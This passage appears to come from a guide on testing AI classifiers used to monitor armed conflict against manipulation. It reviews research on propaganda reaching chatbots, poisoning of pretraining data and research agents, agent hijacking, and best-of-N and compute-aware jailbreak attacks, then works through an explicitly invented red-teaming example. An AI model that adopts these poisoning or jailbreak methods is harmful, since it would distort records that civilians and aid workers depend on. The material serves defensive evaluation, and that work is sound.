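The study tested no frontier models, meaning the most capable systems from the leading companies. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on larger models. It asked six models whether texts described human rights violations. The texts were 1,000 Telegram posts in Russian and Ukrainian about the war in Ukraine, and a set of English-language news about attacks on human rights defenders. For each text, only the language of the instructions changed, to languages including Chinese, Arabic, Lingala and Burmese.

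The F1 scores of four larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini, varied by less than 0.03 across languages. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed violations and false alarms. The scores of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B varied by 0.35 to 0.40. With instructions in Lingala or Burmese, these two models flagged more than 80% of harmless texts as violations.

Nemkova and colleagues attribute the difference to alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions, rather than to model size. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, because the unsteady models were also small. The steadier models also varied somewhat. For more than 80% of the languages tested, Claude Sonnet 4's labels differed by a small but statistically detectable amount from those it gave with English instructions.

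This is only a reason to expect that larger models would do better than Muki and Owolabi's four. A change in the language of the instructions depends on who is using the system and is not an attempt to mislead it. A model could be unaffected by that change and still respond to the word "unprovoked".

### Who asks about the airstrike

The language of a question can matter a great deal when a user asks a model for facts instead of giving it a text to label. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds, all taken from an academic database of political violence. They gave the date and place of each airstrike, and asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

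The model's death estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, give or take 11 points, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, give or take 12. The model was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened or to describe a different event when asked in the attacker's language. When asked in Turkish about Turkish airstrikes, for example, it repeatedly described 13 people killed in a cave by the Kurdish armed group PKK. If such evasive answers are counted as zero deaths, the gap exceeds 50%.

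The model's Arabic answers appear to overstate the death tolls. Steinert and Kazenwadel compared them with Arabic news reports from the days after each strike, and the model's figures were well above those in the press, which agreed with the database. They think the model could not match a particular strike to its death toll and gave numbers from deadlier, better-known attacks instead. The model had few Turkish figures to draw on; a search of the Turkish press found a death toll for only one of the 50 strikes.

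A smaller check on GPT-4, with ten strikes from each conflict, produced results in the same direction. Both models are now old, but the problem has not disappeared. In January 2026, the Policy Genome project put seven questions based on Russian propaganda to Western, Russian and Chinese models and found that the language of the question affected how likely the answers were to contain disinformation (Euronews, 2026).

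Steinert and Kazenwadel's experiment shows fragility rather than deliberate manipulation, since nobody planted anything and the researchers chose the languages. But the Turkish result points to a slow and deniable form of influence. A government that keeps casualty figures out of its own press also keeps them out of the text from which models learn its language. The study can't show whether any government has done this to influence models.

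### Place names and satellite images

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that someone can deliberately build an object to fool an image classifier, which mistook their turtle for a rifle. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, found that current models can make errors on satellite images even when no one is trying to fool them.

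Researchers collected 240 pairs of images from 43 disasters. Each pair had one image from before the disaster, with every building standing, and one from after it, with visible damage. They then asked 27 models, 14 open and 13 proprietary, whether an image showed damaged buildings. In some requests, a sentence before the question named a place but never mentioned a disaster.

Naming the place shown in a picture raised the models' rate of false alarms on undamaged buildings from 7.4% to 12.6%, and adding the date of the disaster raised it to 21.6%. Recent models were also affected, and the place name alone added 12 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol. One model correctly reported no damage in an image of the port of Beirut from before the 2020 explosion, but reported damage when the request named the port. Showing the models images from before and after the disaster together tripled the effect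 of the place name on undamaged scenes.

The cause seems to be information the models learned from their training text. The more familiar a disaster was to the open models, the more the mention of its place and date affected their answers. For unfamiliar disasters, the same mention caused no false alarms. Tests of the open models' internal workings showed that they still registered the visual difference between damaged and intact buildings, but the learned information about the disaster then shifted the answer towards damage.

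The same weakness affected advice in simulated emergencies. Chen and colleagues gave the models one search-and-rescue team and two sites, one damaged and one intact. The models sent the team to the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the name of a place where a disaster had happened than when it had the name of a place with no well-known disaster. The effect appeared in 26 of the 27 models. No human analyst took part, so the experiment didn't measure how many of these recommendations a rescue coordinator would have followed.

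This too is fragility, since the place names were meant to give ordinary context. However, one part of the experiment, which attached the wrong place names to images, comes close to a test of false labelling. Naming the place of a different well-known disaster raised false alarms from 10.0% to 13.1% in the open models, but did not raise them in the proprietary ones. Naming a place with no well-known disaster reduced detection of real damage from 68.5% to 54.5%, with declines in 26 of the 27 models. On these figures, an official would have limited success inventing damage by mislabelling images, but an army could use the same method to conceal damage fairly effectively.

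An obvious defence is to tell the models to rely only on what the image shows. This cut the effect of place and date from 14.5 points to 3.3, but it also lowered detection of real damage by 21.3 points. A tester who measured only false alarms would have missed that drop and judged the defence a success.

### False material for models to find

Russian propaganda is the clearest case of manipulation by a real adversary. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard argued that the network was "grooming" the models by flooding the web with false claims so that they would pick them up in training or in searches.

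*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit from the following month, disputes this. The researchers put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four cited Pravda in support of a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions and for counting answers in which the chatbot flagged the claim as disinformation.

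All 34 citations came in response to questions drawn from NewsGuard's list or written to match details found only in Pravda stories. The authors conclude that the citations resulted from data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that unreliable ones fill the search results. They acknowledge that the finding is preliminary because they tested only 13 questions on a single day, and that people can create data voids on purpose.

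The audit is more reassuring for the general public than for people who monitor conflict, because a killing in a remote village is nearly a data void from the start. There may be only one radio report and one press release, and a party that closes the road to journalists can ensure that only the press release exists. It makes little difference to an analyst who receives the false account whether a propagandist "groomed" the model or simply published where nobody else did.

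A later study looked at a source that seems designed to mislead humanitarian systems. The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights organisation, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and both the US and the EU have sanctioned it. The British think tank Demos took 50 claims from its articles and asked models from five companies questions based on them in English, French and German. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that models from all five companies cited the foundation favourably. The models endorsed its claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers, discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions in 30.9%, and rejected or debunked the claims in some way in 52%.

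The companies that replied disputed that the test reflected their products. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the model tested had been available only to developers and was now retired, and Mistral distinguished the raw model that Demos used from its finished assistant. The objection is fair for ordinary users, but humanitarian organisations that build their own tools often buy this kind of developer access. The percentages also come from answers to questions written around propaganda, so they do not estimate how often a caseworker or analyst would encounter propaganda.

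Both studies involve deliberate deception by a real adversary, unlike the experiments on wording, language or place names. Neither proves that the adversary set out to deceive machines, because the material would look much the same if it were aimed only at human readers.

Other researchers have tested direct attacks on models. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) concerns AI agents that search the web and write up what they find. These agents tend to retrieve the same public pages for many related questions, so text that an outsider adds to one of those pages can reach many answers. The paper distinguishes between an agent retrieving the altered page, citing it, and repeating the planted claim. This distinction also helps in interpreting the propaganda studies, since a model may cite a page while debunking it.

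Planted text can also reach a model earlier, through the web pages that developers collect for training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), all three formats of planted text strongly contaminated base models, which are models that developers have not yet turned into assistants. Developers filter web text before training, but the filters judge whole documents and mainly remove low-quality writing. They are not designed to catch a false passage in an otherwise normal page.

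## How to test a system against manipulation, step by step

Official guidance on testing AI contains little about manipulation. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from NIST's AI centre in early 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from a network of government AI institutes, excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results. In August 2026 NIST published a draft four-stage method for building tailored evaluations, summarised in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). An agency that wants to test a system against manipulation therefore has to put together much of the procedure itself, largely from research papers.

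The following example and its results are invented. An aid agency works in a border region where the newspapers are in French and most local radio is in Hausa. It wants software to label each report of violence with one of ACLED's six event types. The software transcribes radio bulletins, translates the Hausa into French, retrieves earlier reports about the same place and gives all of this to a language model, which returns a label. A reviewer can change the label before the event reaches the protection officer's map of attacks on civilians.

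### The decision and the manipulator

The evaluators start with the protection officer's decision about where to send staff. If the system labels an attack on civilians as a battle, the village disappears from the map and the survivors may get no visit. If it labels a battle as an attack on civilians, the agency may send staff towards a front line or repeat a false accusation. The agency decides that missing an attack on civilians is the worse error, so it devotes most of the test to that error and the rest to the opposite one. An organisation that publishes accusations might choose the reverse. Each organisation should choose before it has any results, or it will be tempted to emphasise the error that the system avoids.

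They then write the threat model. The main manipulator is the army press office from the earlier table of threat models. It wants the system to label each incident as anything other than violence against civilians. It has one writer, who can spend an afternoon on each incident. It also has friendly newspapers and can get a radio station to read its text in Hausa. It can't query the agency's system, but it can practise on a similar model.

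On this basis, the evaluators set an attack budget of 20 drafts per report, at about five minutes a draft. They also let their own writers see the system's label after each draft, which the press office could not do. The test will therefore somewhat overstate the danger, which is safer than understating it.

### Testing the whole chain

A test of the language model alone would begin with clean French text and miss every error in transcription and translation. In their review of the field, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that language models tend to be less capable and less safe in languages with little training data. If the software translates a Hausa verb for "killed" as "clashed with", the label is probably lost before the language model receives the report.

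The evaluators submit each report in the form the system would receive in real use, as a radio recording or a newspaper page, and save the output of every stage. When a label changes, they can trace the change to the transcript, the translation, the retrieved documents or the model. People who see only the final output tend to miss risks, according to studies that Ziosi and colleagues cite.

The evaluators test retrieval separately. In a sealed copy of the archive, they plant one army statement that three newspapers have reprinted and check whether the system treats it as three independent accounts. They also submit pairs of reports that contradict each other. The system should refer these pairs to the reviewer instead of assigning one of the six labels.

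The test copy must have the same model version, instructions and tools as the system that staff will use. Muki and Owolabi found that even the number of worked examples in the instructions can change a model's errors.

### Paired reports with confirmed labels

For each language, the evaluators collect 260 real reports of attacks on civilians. A writer fluent in that language makes two altered versions of each report. One adds the kind of excuse or attribution that a press office would use. The other, a control, adds neutral text of about the same length in about the same place. The Hausa writer, for example, works from Hausa propaganda, because local broadcasters might never use a phrase translated from French.

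Some of the neutral edits should change only the layout or punctuation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of weaknesses in AI evaluation, cites an experiment in which small formatting changes shifted an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The evaluators also submit some reports twice, unchanged, to measure how often the system gives different outputs for the same report.

Three coders from the region then label every version without knowing which versions belong together or which contain propaganda. The evaluators keep a report only if all three coders label all its versions as violence against civilians. Suppose 200 reports remain in each language. The results should also include the 60 that drop out, because they are probably the less clear incidents, and the system's performance on them remains unknown.

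### What a single edit does

Before any edits, the system correctly labels 180 of the 200 French reports and 150 of the 200 Hausa reports. The flip rate covers only these correctly labelled reports. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule.

| | French | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed attacks on civilians | 200 | 200 |
| Correct before any edit | 180 | 150 |
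| Changed by the hostile edit | 18 (10%) | 36 (24%) |
| Changed by the neutral edit | 9 (5%) | 21 (14%) |
| Hostile minus neutral | 5 points | 10 points |
| Correct both before and after the hostile edit | 162 of 200 (81%) | 114 of 200 (57%) |

Every report in this table describes an attack on civilians, so every change of label removes an attacked village from the map. The flip rate therefore includes only harmful changes, not corrections.

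Subtracting the control rate from the flip rate shows how much the propaganda adds to the system's ordinary instability. It adds 5 points in French (10 − 5) and 10 points in Hausa (24 − 14). More than half of the Hausa flip rate would probably have remained if the press office had made only a harmless change, so the agency should look at its translation software before it addresses the propaganda.

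Both differences are uncertain. Each report received both edits, so the evaluators can count the reports whose label changed under one edit but not the other. Suppose 24 Hausa reports changed label only under the hostile edit and 9 only under the neutral one. The difference is (24 − 9) / 150, or 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 17. If the French counts are 13 and 4, the interval runs from just above zero to about 9 points, which is weak evidence that the propaganda has any effect in French.

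The subtraction shows whether wording matters, but the survivors in the village are no better off if their report was lost because of a comma. The figure in the last row of the table is therefore the most useful one for the protection officer.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the agency replaces the translation software, and in a new test 50 hostile edits of 50 fresh reports change no labels. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance:

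p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 50 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%, and with 100 it is 3.0%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean trials, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. If the system fails once, the 1% claim requires 473 trials. These numbers apply to each language separately, since 299 clean trials mostly in French provide little evidence about the failure rate in Hausa.

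The test's weak point is its assumption that the trials are independent. Collecting 299 confirmed reports is slow, so an evaluator might reach that number by writing 23 versions of each of 13 reports. But versions of the same report tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would contain only 13 independent trials, and the bound would be 21% instead of 1%. The truth usually lies in between, but an evaluator can't tell where from a run with no failures, because there is no pattern of failures to analyse.

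When a test produces failures, evaluators can estimate how much the failures cluster. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, recommend explicit statistical models that divide the variation in results among its sources and estimate the difficulty of each test item. For the agency, such a model could separate the effects of the report, the language and the person who wrote the edit.

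The bound also applies only to edits like those in the test. The 299 hostile edits are typical of what the evaluators' writers produce, but a manipulator will look for an unusual phrase that works.

### Letting the evaluators try again

A press officer whose first draft fails will write another, so testers must be free to do the same. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends fixing the number of attempts before the test and reporting results at several points along the way. Otherwise, testers could stop at whichever number makes the system look best. The paper also recommends recording how varied the attempts were and what testers did after an early success.

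For this stage, the evaluators return to the original system and use 60 new reports in each language, all of which the system labels correctly before any edits. The writers can try up to 20 drafts per report and stop when the label changes.

| Drafts allowed | French reports changed | Hausa reports changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 60 (10%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| 5 | 9 of 60 (15%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
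| 20 | 12 of 60 (20%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |

The controls need the same number of tries. Twenty harmless rewordings will also change some labels by chance, so comparing the 55% with a control rate from single edits would be unfair. If the labels of 20 of the 60 Hausa reports (33%) change under at least one of 20 neutral edits, the fair difference is 55 − 33 = 22 percentage points.

Even when a manipulation attempt rarely succeeds, the chance of at least one success rises quickly with repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. So an agency could complete 299 clean trials, correctly report a rate below 1%, and still be using a system that a manipulator can usually defeat within 100 attempts.

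The 63% also assumes that the attempts are independent, and the true figure can be lower or higher if they aren't. Suppose that any rewording changes the system's answer on one report in 100, and no rewording changes it on the other 99. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but 100 attempts on each report will succeed on only 1% of reports. Near-identical drafts also lower the figure, because the hundredth adds almost nothing to the first. A writer who learns from each failure raises it, because later drafts have a better chance than early ones.

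The French results show how large the gap can be. With an independent 10% chance per draft, 20 drafts would have changed 88% of the reports, but the writers changed only 20%. Real tests show the same pattern. When CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, repeated its attempts to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, a Weights & Biases summary of CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, gives these figures. If every attempt had carried the same independent 57% chance, two attempts would have reached 82%, so some tasks must have been much harder to hijack than others.

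Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this variation into a forecast. They studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests that it should refuse. Their method gives each request its own chance of success and estimates from a modest number of attempts how those chances are spread. If a share S of the items has failed after n attempts, the predicted share after N attempts is

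1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted spread. A small α means many items almost never fail, so extra attempts add little. With 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. For the French reports, an α of 0.05 would give 1 − 0.80 × (20/200)^0.05, or about 29% after 200 drafts. That forecast assumes the writer keeps making the same kind of attempt, so it would be too low for a writer who keeps improving.

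Rankings can also reverse with repeated attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first try but more successful by the fifteenth. A buyer who compares two classifiers on single attempts could similarly choose the one that is weaker against a persistent opponent.

### Counting the effort

The French failure rate is 10% or 20%, depending on how long the writers kept going. Neither number means much unless we know how much effort it took. Computer security specialists have long measured protection by the work an intruder must do. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models, in a method called compute-aware evaluation.

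The study measures effort in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs, because attempts at different attacks require very different amounts of computation. One attack picks from a set of ready-made templates. Another uses a second language model to rewrite the request after each refusal. The most computationally demanding one uses the target model's internal numbers to search for text that defeats it, and evaluates 128 candidates at every step. Allowing ten steps of each would therefore give some attacks far more computation than others.

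The researchers ran these attacks on ten models, with 200 harmful requests and up to ten steps per request, and repeated everything ten times. They added up the computation by the target model, by any helper model and by the AI judge that decided whether an attempt had succeeded. They then plotted the share of requests that had succeeded against the average computation spent, and read off the point at which the share reached half. The results for the smallest and largest versions of the model Qwen2.5 show what the method adds:

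| Attack | Success, small model | Cost of reaching 50% | Success, large model | Cost of reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 99% | 8.2 | 94% | 22.8 |
| Rewriting by a second model | 99% | 15.5 | 97% | 38.9 |
| Search using the model's internals | 99% | 20.0 | 73% | 399.7 |

Computation is measured in trillions of operations. The templates succeed almost equally often on both models, but they need nearly three times as much computation to break the larger one. The more computationally intensive search needs 20 times as much for the larger model as for the smaller one. An evaluator who ran only that search would think the larger model was well protected, even though the templates break it with about a seventeenth of the computation.

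Some other results should worry anyone who tests an early version of a system and then deploys a later one. On the Tulu 3 model, the templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage of safety-relevant training and on 90% after the last. Extra safety training made a Qwen3 model slightly more resistant to the templates, but the success rate of the more intensive search rose from 36% to 67%. The effort needed to reach 50% success on that model also varied about fivefold between types of harm, so an average can hide one type that is much easier to elicit. Text that the researchers had optimised on a small open model also worked on 15% of requests to a different, larger model, so what the press office learns by practising on a downloaded model could work on another one too.

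Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their AI judge makes mistakes, that all successes count equally however harmful, and that none of their attacks adapted to a particular defence. Counting operations also poorly measures the agency's main threat, because a person writing press releases uses hardly any computation. The evaluators should count drafts and working hours instead. In the example, the French writers needed 1,020 drafts for 12 successes, or 85 drafts and about seven hours per success. The Hausa writers needed 690 drafts for 33 successes, or 21 drafts and less than two hours per success, which fits within an afternoon.

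Testers will probably keep finding failures as they put more computation into their attacks. Howe and colleagues attacked text classifiers, which are closer to the agency's system than chatbots are, and found that success rose smoothly with the computation used, even against models trained on earlier attacks. Larger models weren't reliably harder to defeat, and on a spam-filtering task, one model was easier to defeat than another that was less than one-fiftieth its size. The attacks added meaningless strings that no newspaper would print, so the exact success rates don't carry over to press releases.

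### Fixed tests, automated search and human testers

The agency's 400 confirmed reports, with their altered versions, now form a fixed test set. Staff can run it on every new version of the software in an hour and see whether that version does worse. But the set contains only the manipulations its writers thought of, and a developer with access to it can train the system to pass. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 12 defences whose developers had mostly reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the study's researchers designed attacks for each defence, more than 90% succeeded.

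*EvalSafetyGap* suggests combining a stable core of test items, for comparison over time, with new ones that developers have not seen. But outsiders can't check whether secret items are fair.

In an automated search, a program writes and submits thousands of rewordings overnight. It is good at finding weaknesses that would not occur to a person, such as a label that depends on a closing bracket. Because it is bad at judging meaning, many of its successes will be texts that change the facts or that nobody would publish. The coders must therefore check every success before it counts. A program that writes poor Hausa will also make the Hausa system look safer than it is.

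Human testers understand the setting. Someone who grew up in the region may know that the army's usual phrase for a village raid sounds harmless to outsiders, and try that phrase first. NIST favours competitions among human testers because real attackers keep finding new methods and adapt them to a particular target, and fixed benchmarks do not capture this.

Human testers also miss many problems. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that red teaming depends on the testers' skill, is often not rigorous in practice and regularly fails to find problems before deployment. They mention a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models already deployed by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Their review doesn't estimate what share of failures red teams miss, so testers have no standard way to adjust for missed failures when a test finds none.

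The formula for clean trials doesn't apply to red teaming, because it assumes a random sample and red teamers choose what to try. Two teams that work separately can provide a rough estimate of how many weaknesses the system has, using a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. The teams have found 18 between them, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, since both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses and miss the difficult ones.

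The agency should start with human testers, because they can discover which kinds of wording matter. It can then use automated search to look for variants of what they found, and add the confirmed successes to the fixed set.

### Does the reviewer catch it?

The steps so far test the label before a person reviews it. The agency will say that its reviewer corrects mistakes, and the evaluators should test that claim as strictly as they tested the software.

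Experiments with planted errors give reason to doubt that human reviewers will catch manipulation. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (2026), participants looking for doctors' notes altered with AI caught only 125 of 348 (36%), even though they knew some notes might be fake. More than half of the notes they flagged were genuine. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's assessments of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. But they often noticed an error without changing their own rating, revising only 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong, against 17% where it was right.

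A clearer display may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the screen people use to check AI agents' work. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Time for checking matters more, at least in a test of an AI reviewer. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed company figures in which the experimenters had planted one mistake. It never caught the mistake without looking anything up, but caught it 32% of the time with one look-up, 48% with three and every time with nine. The study did not test people, but it suggests that a catch rate, like a failure rate, should be reported with the effort involved. For example, a report should state whether a reviewer had 30 seconds per report, or ten minutes and the original recording.

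*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for such tests in science that transfers well. The tester first establishes the right answer independently, then introduces one known change. The tester compares how the checker performs under ordinary working conditions with how it performs when explicitly told to look for errors, and records what the checker could consult and how long it took.

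The agency's evaluators then give reviewers 200 cases. In 40 cases, a hostile draft from the earlier stage changed the label, and in the other 160 the label is correct. Half of the reviewers receive their normal instructions and half receive a warning about manipulation. All have the sources and time they would have on a working day. If only the warned reviewers do well, routine review is a weak safeguard.

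Suppose the unwarned reviewers restore the right label in 16 of the 40 manipulated cases (40%) and wrongly change 16 of the 160 correct ones (10%). If this 40% catch rate is the same in both languages, the share of Hausa reports that a press officer with 20 drafts can remove from the map falls from 55% to 33% (55 × 0.6), and the share of French reports falls from 20% to 12%. With only 40 manipulated cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 25% to 57%.

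Evaluators should plant cases that have already fooled the software. A reviewer might catch most random mistakes and still accept these, because wording that misleads a language model may also mislead a tired person. Evaluators should also avoid planting too many. In this test, one case in five was manipulated, and half of the reviewers' changes were right. If the true proportion is one in 100, among 1,000 reports the same reviewers would correct 4 of the 10 manipulated labels and wrongly change 99 correct ones. In real work, reviewers who find that nearly all their suspicions are wrong may soon stop acting on them.

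### Reporting what the evaluators did not test

The write-up should let another team repeat the test and let the protection officer understand it. It needs to identify the version of each component and include the threat model, the number of reports the coders rejected, the control rates, the results at each budget, the hours spent and the conditions of the human review. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, suggests that operators can also use red-team results as a guide to a system's particular weaknesses. Callahan works for Scale AI, which develops such evaluations, but the suggestion is sensible. A reviewer who knows that the system is weakest on Hausa reports with army attributions can spend the extra ten minutes on those.

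The list of omissions takes more discipline to write, because the work is unpleasant. In the example, the evaluators did not test photographs, faked voices on the radio or broadcasts that switch between Hausa and French. They had no access to the language model's training data, so they can't rule out a backdoor. They did not test an employee who edits the database, or a press office that works for a month instead of an afternoon. They also tested the armed group's attempts to pass battles off as massacres on only 50 reports, so even if none had succeeded, the failure rate could be almost 6%.

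## What counts as passing, and how long a result stays valid

A test like the one in the border region produces a set of failure rates, and someone then has to decide whether they are low enough. *Securing AI-based Security Systems* (Scott-Hayward, 2022) proposed that no AI-based security system be accepted without evidence that its adversarial robustness had been tested. Read literally, this requirement could be met by a system with terrible results, as long as someone had tested it. Scott-Hayward also called for standardised evaluation, with agreed datasets, threat models, techniques and metrics, but did not include an agreed pass mark in that list.

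### Four kinds of pass mark

The simplest pass mark is a fixed limit on the failure rate. For example, a system might pass if manipulation hides no more than 10% of attacks on civilians. Anyone can check whether a system meets the limit, and suppliers know what to aim for. But the rule must also fix the attack budget. In the earlier example, a supplier could have met a 30% limit in Hausa by allowing the attacker one draft per report instead of 20.

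An agency can instead require the system to do no worse than the people who do the job now. This matches the choice it faces, because those people will go on making mistakes if it rejects the software. But if the current process is poor, a poor system can pass. A machine's errors are also easier to exploit. Ten coders will probably fall for different tricks on different days, but a phrase that fools the software may work repeatedly in every office that uses it.

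A weighted limit on expected harm counts each error according to the damage it does:

expected harm = (weight of a missed attack × number missed) + (weight of a false allegation × number made)

The system passes if its errors, each weighted by severity, add up to less than a set limit. Choosing the weights makes the agency state how bad it considers each error, but the result can look more scientific than it is, because the weights are opinions.

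The last option is a documented judgement, in which a named person records that the remaining risk is acceptable, and why. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, follows this approach. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify what level is acceptable. The person making the judgement can consider facts that a score leaves out, such as a cluster of failures in one district, but can also justify almost anything, so the criteria need to be in writing before the results arrive.

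### One set of results, four verdicts

Suppose the agency has replaced its translation software and repeats the test on 200 confirmed attacks on civilians and 200 confirmed battles. One team of writers tries to hide the attacks, as the army press office would, and another tries to make the battles look like massacres, as an armed group might. Each team gets five drafts per report.

The evaluators run the same contest against the coders who currently label the reports by hand. The writers produce new drafts, because drafts chosen to fool the software would make the coders look better than they are. The invented figures below count wrong entries in the final record after any human review, including reports that were already wrong before anyone altered them.

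| | Software, French | Software, Hausa | Coders, French | Coders, Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on civilians recorded as something else | 5 of 100 | 19 of 100 | 21 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Battles recorded as attacks on civilians | 6 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

The four pass marks give different verdicts on the software:

| Pass mark | The agency's rule | Result | Verdict |
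|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed failure rate | Miss at most 10% of attacks on civilians | 12% | Fail |
| No worse than people | Make no more errors in total than the coders | 40 against 42 | Pass |
| Weighted harm | At most 90 points a year | 84 points | Pass |
| Documented judgement | The director must find the remaining risk acceptable | Acceptable in French only | Partial pass |

The software fails the fixed limit because it missed 24 of the 200 attacks. Its 5% miss rate in French is within the limit, but with only 100 reports, the one-sided 95% upper bound on that rate is just over 10%. The software would also fail in French if the agency applied its limit to the upper bound.

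The comparison with the coders is also less clear than the verdict implies. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference in total error rates runs from about 5 percentage points lower for the software to about 4 points higher. "No significant difference" is an easy standard to meet, because a difference would rarely be significant in a very small test. The agency should decide in advance how much higher an error rate it would tolerate, then require the whole interval to stay within that margin. This software would fail if the margin were 3 points.

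For the weighted limit, the agency expects people to try to distort 100 reports of attacks on civilians and 300 reports of battles each year. At the rates in the test, the software would miss 12 attacks and make 24 false allegations. The agency gives a missed attack five points and a false allegation one, so the software's total is 5 × 12 + 24 = 84. The coders would miss 18 attacks and make 9 false allegations, for a total of 99, and so would fail the limit that the software passes.

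The director notices that 19 of the 24 missed attacks were in Hausa, where the software misses more attacks than the coders do. People who depend on Hausa radio would bear most of the harm, while the improvement would go to areas that French newspapers cover. The director therefore approves the software for French reports and leaves Hausa to the coders.

### Which mistake is worse?

The five-to-one weighting suits an agency that sends staff to help survivors. An organisation that publishes accusations might reverse it. The software would then score 12 + 5 × 24 = 132 points and the coders 18 + 5 × 9 = 63, so the coders would be a much better choice.

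The software misses 6 fewer attacks a year than the coders but makes 15 more false allegations. It is therefore better only for someone who thinks a missed attack is more than 15 / 6 = 2.5 times as bad as a false allegation. More testing would measure the two error rates more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much worse a missed attack is than a false allegation.

Counting every error equally is still a choice of ratio, one to one. It also makes the result depend on the mix of reports. In the test, half of the reports were attacks on civilians, and the software passed with 40 errors to the coders' 42. In the field, with three battles for every attack, the software would fail, because the same error rates on each type of report would give it 36 errors a year and the coders 27.

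These errors also affect people outside the agency. Wrongly excusing violence helps the perpetrators avoid blame. Wrongly alleging it can expose the accused to sanctions or revenge, and it gives real perpetrators a reason to dismiss the agency's accurate reports. A government facing accusations will want false allegations to count heavily, while a survivors' group will probably want the opposite. The model Gemma, which labelled 18% of Cameroonian battles as attacks on civilians but no attacks as battles, could look excellent or unusable depending on how heavily the test counts each type of error.

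The agency should set error limits for each party to the conflict as well as for each type of error. A system that wrongly clears the army and falsely accuses rebels could have the same error totals as one that treats both sides alike.

The agency's leaders should make these decisions, ideally after consulting people who live in the region. The evaluators should report the error rates separately, so that anyone who disagrees with the weights can apply their own.

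### Standards available in late 2026

The available technical standards mostly set out procedures rather than pass marks that an agency could adopt. None of those described here mentions armed conflict or languages with little training data in its stated scope.

**ISO/IEC 24029** is an international series of standards on the robustness of neural networks, the type of machine learning behind language models and most image classifiers. Part 1, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview of methods. Part 2, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods for proving that a network has a particular robustness property. Part 3, which covers statistical testing, is the most useful for the border-region agency but is still a draft, although ISO listed voting on it as closed by mid-2026.

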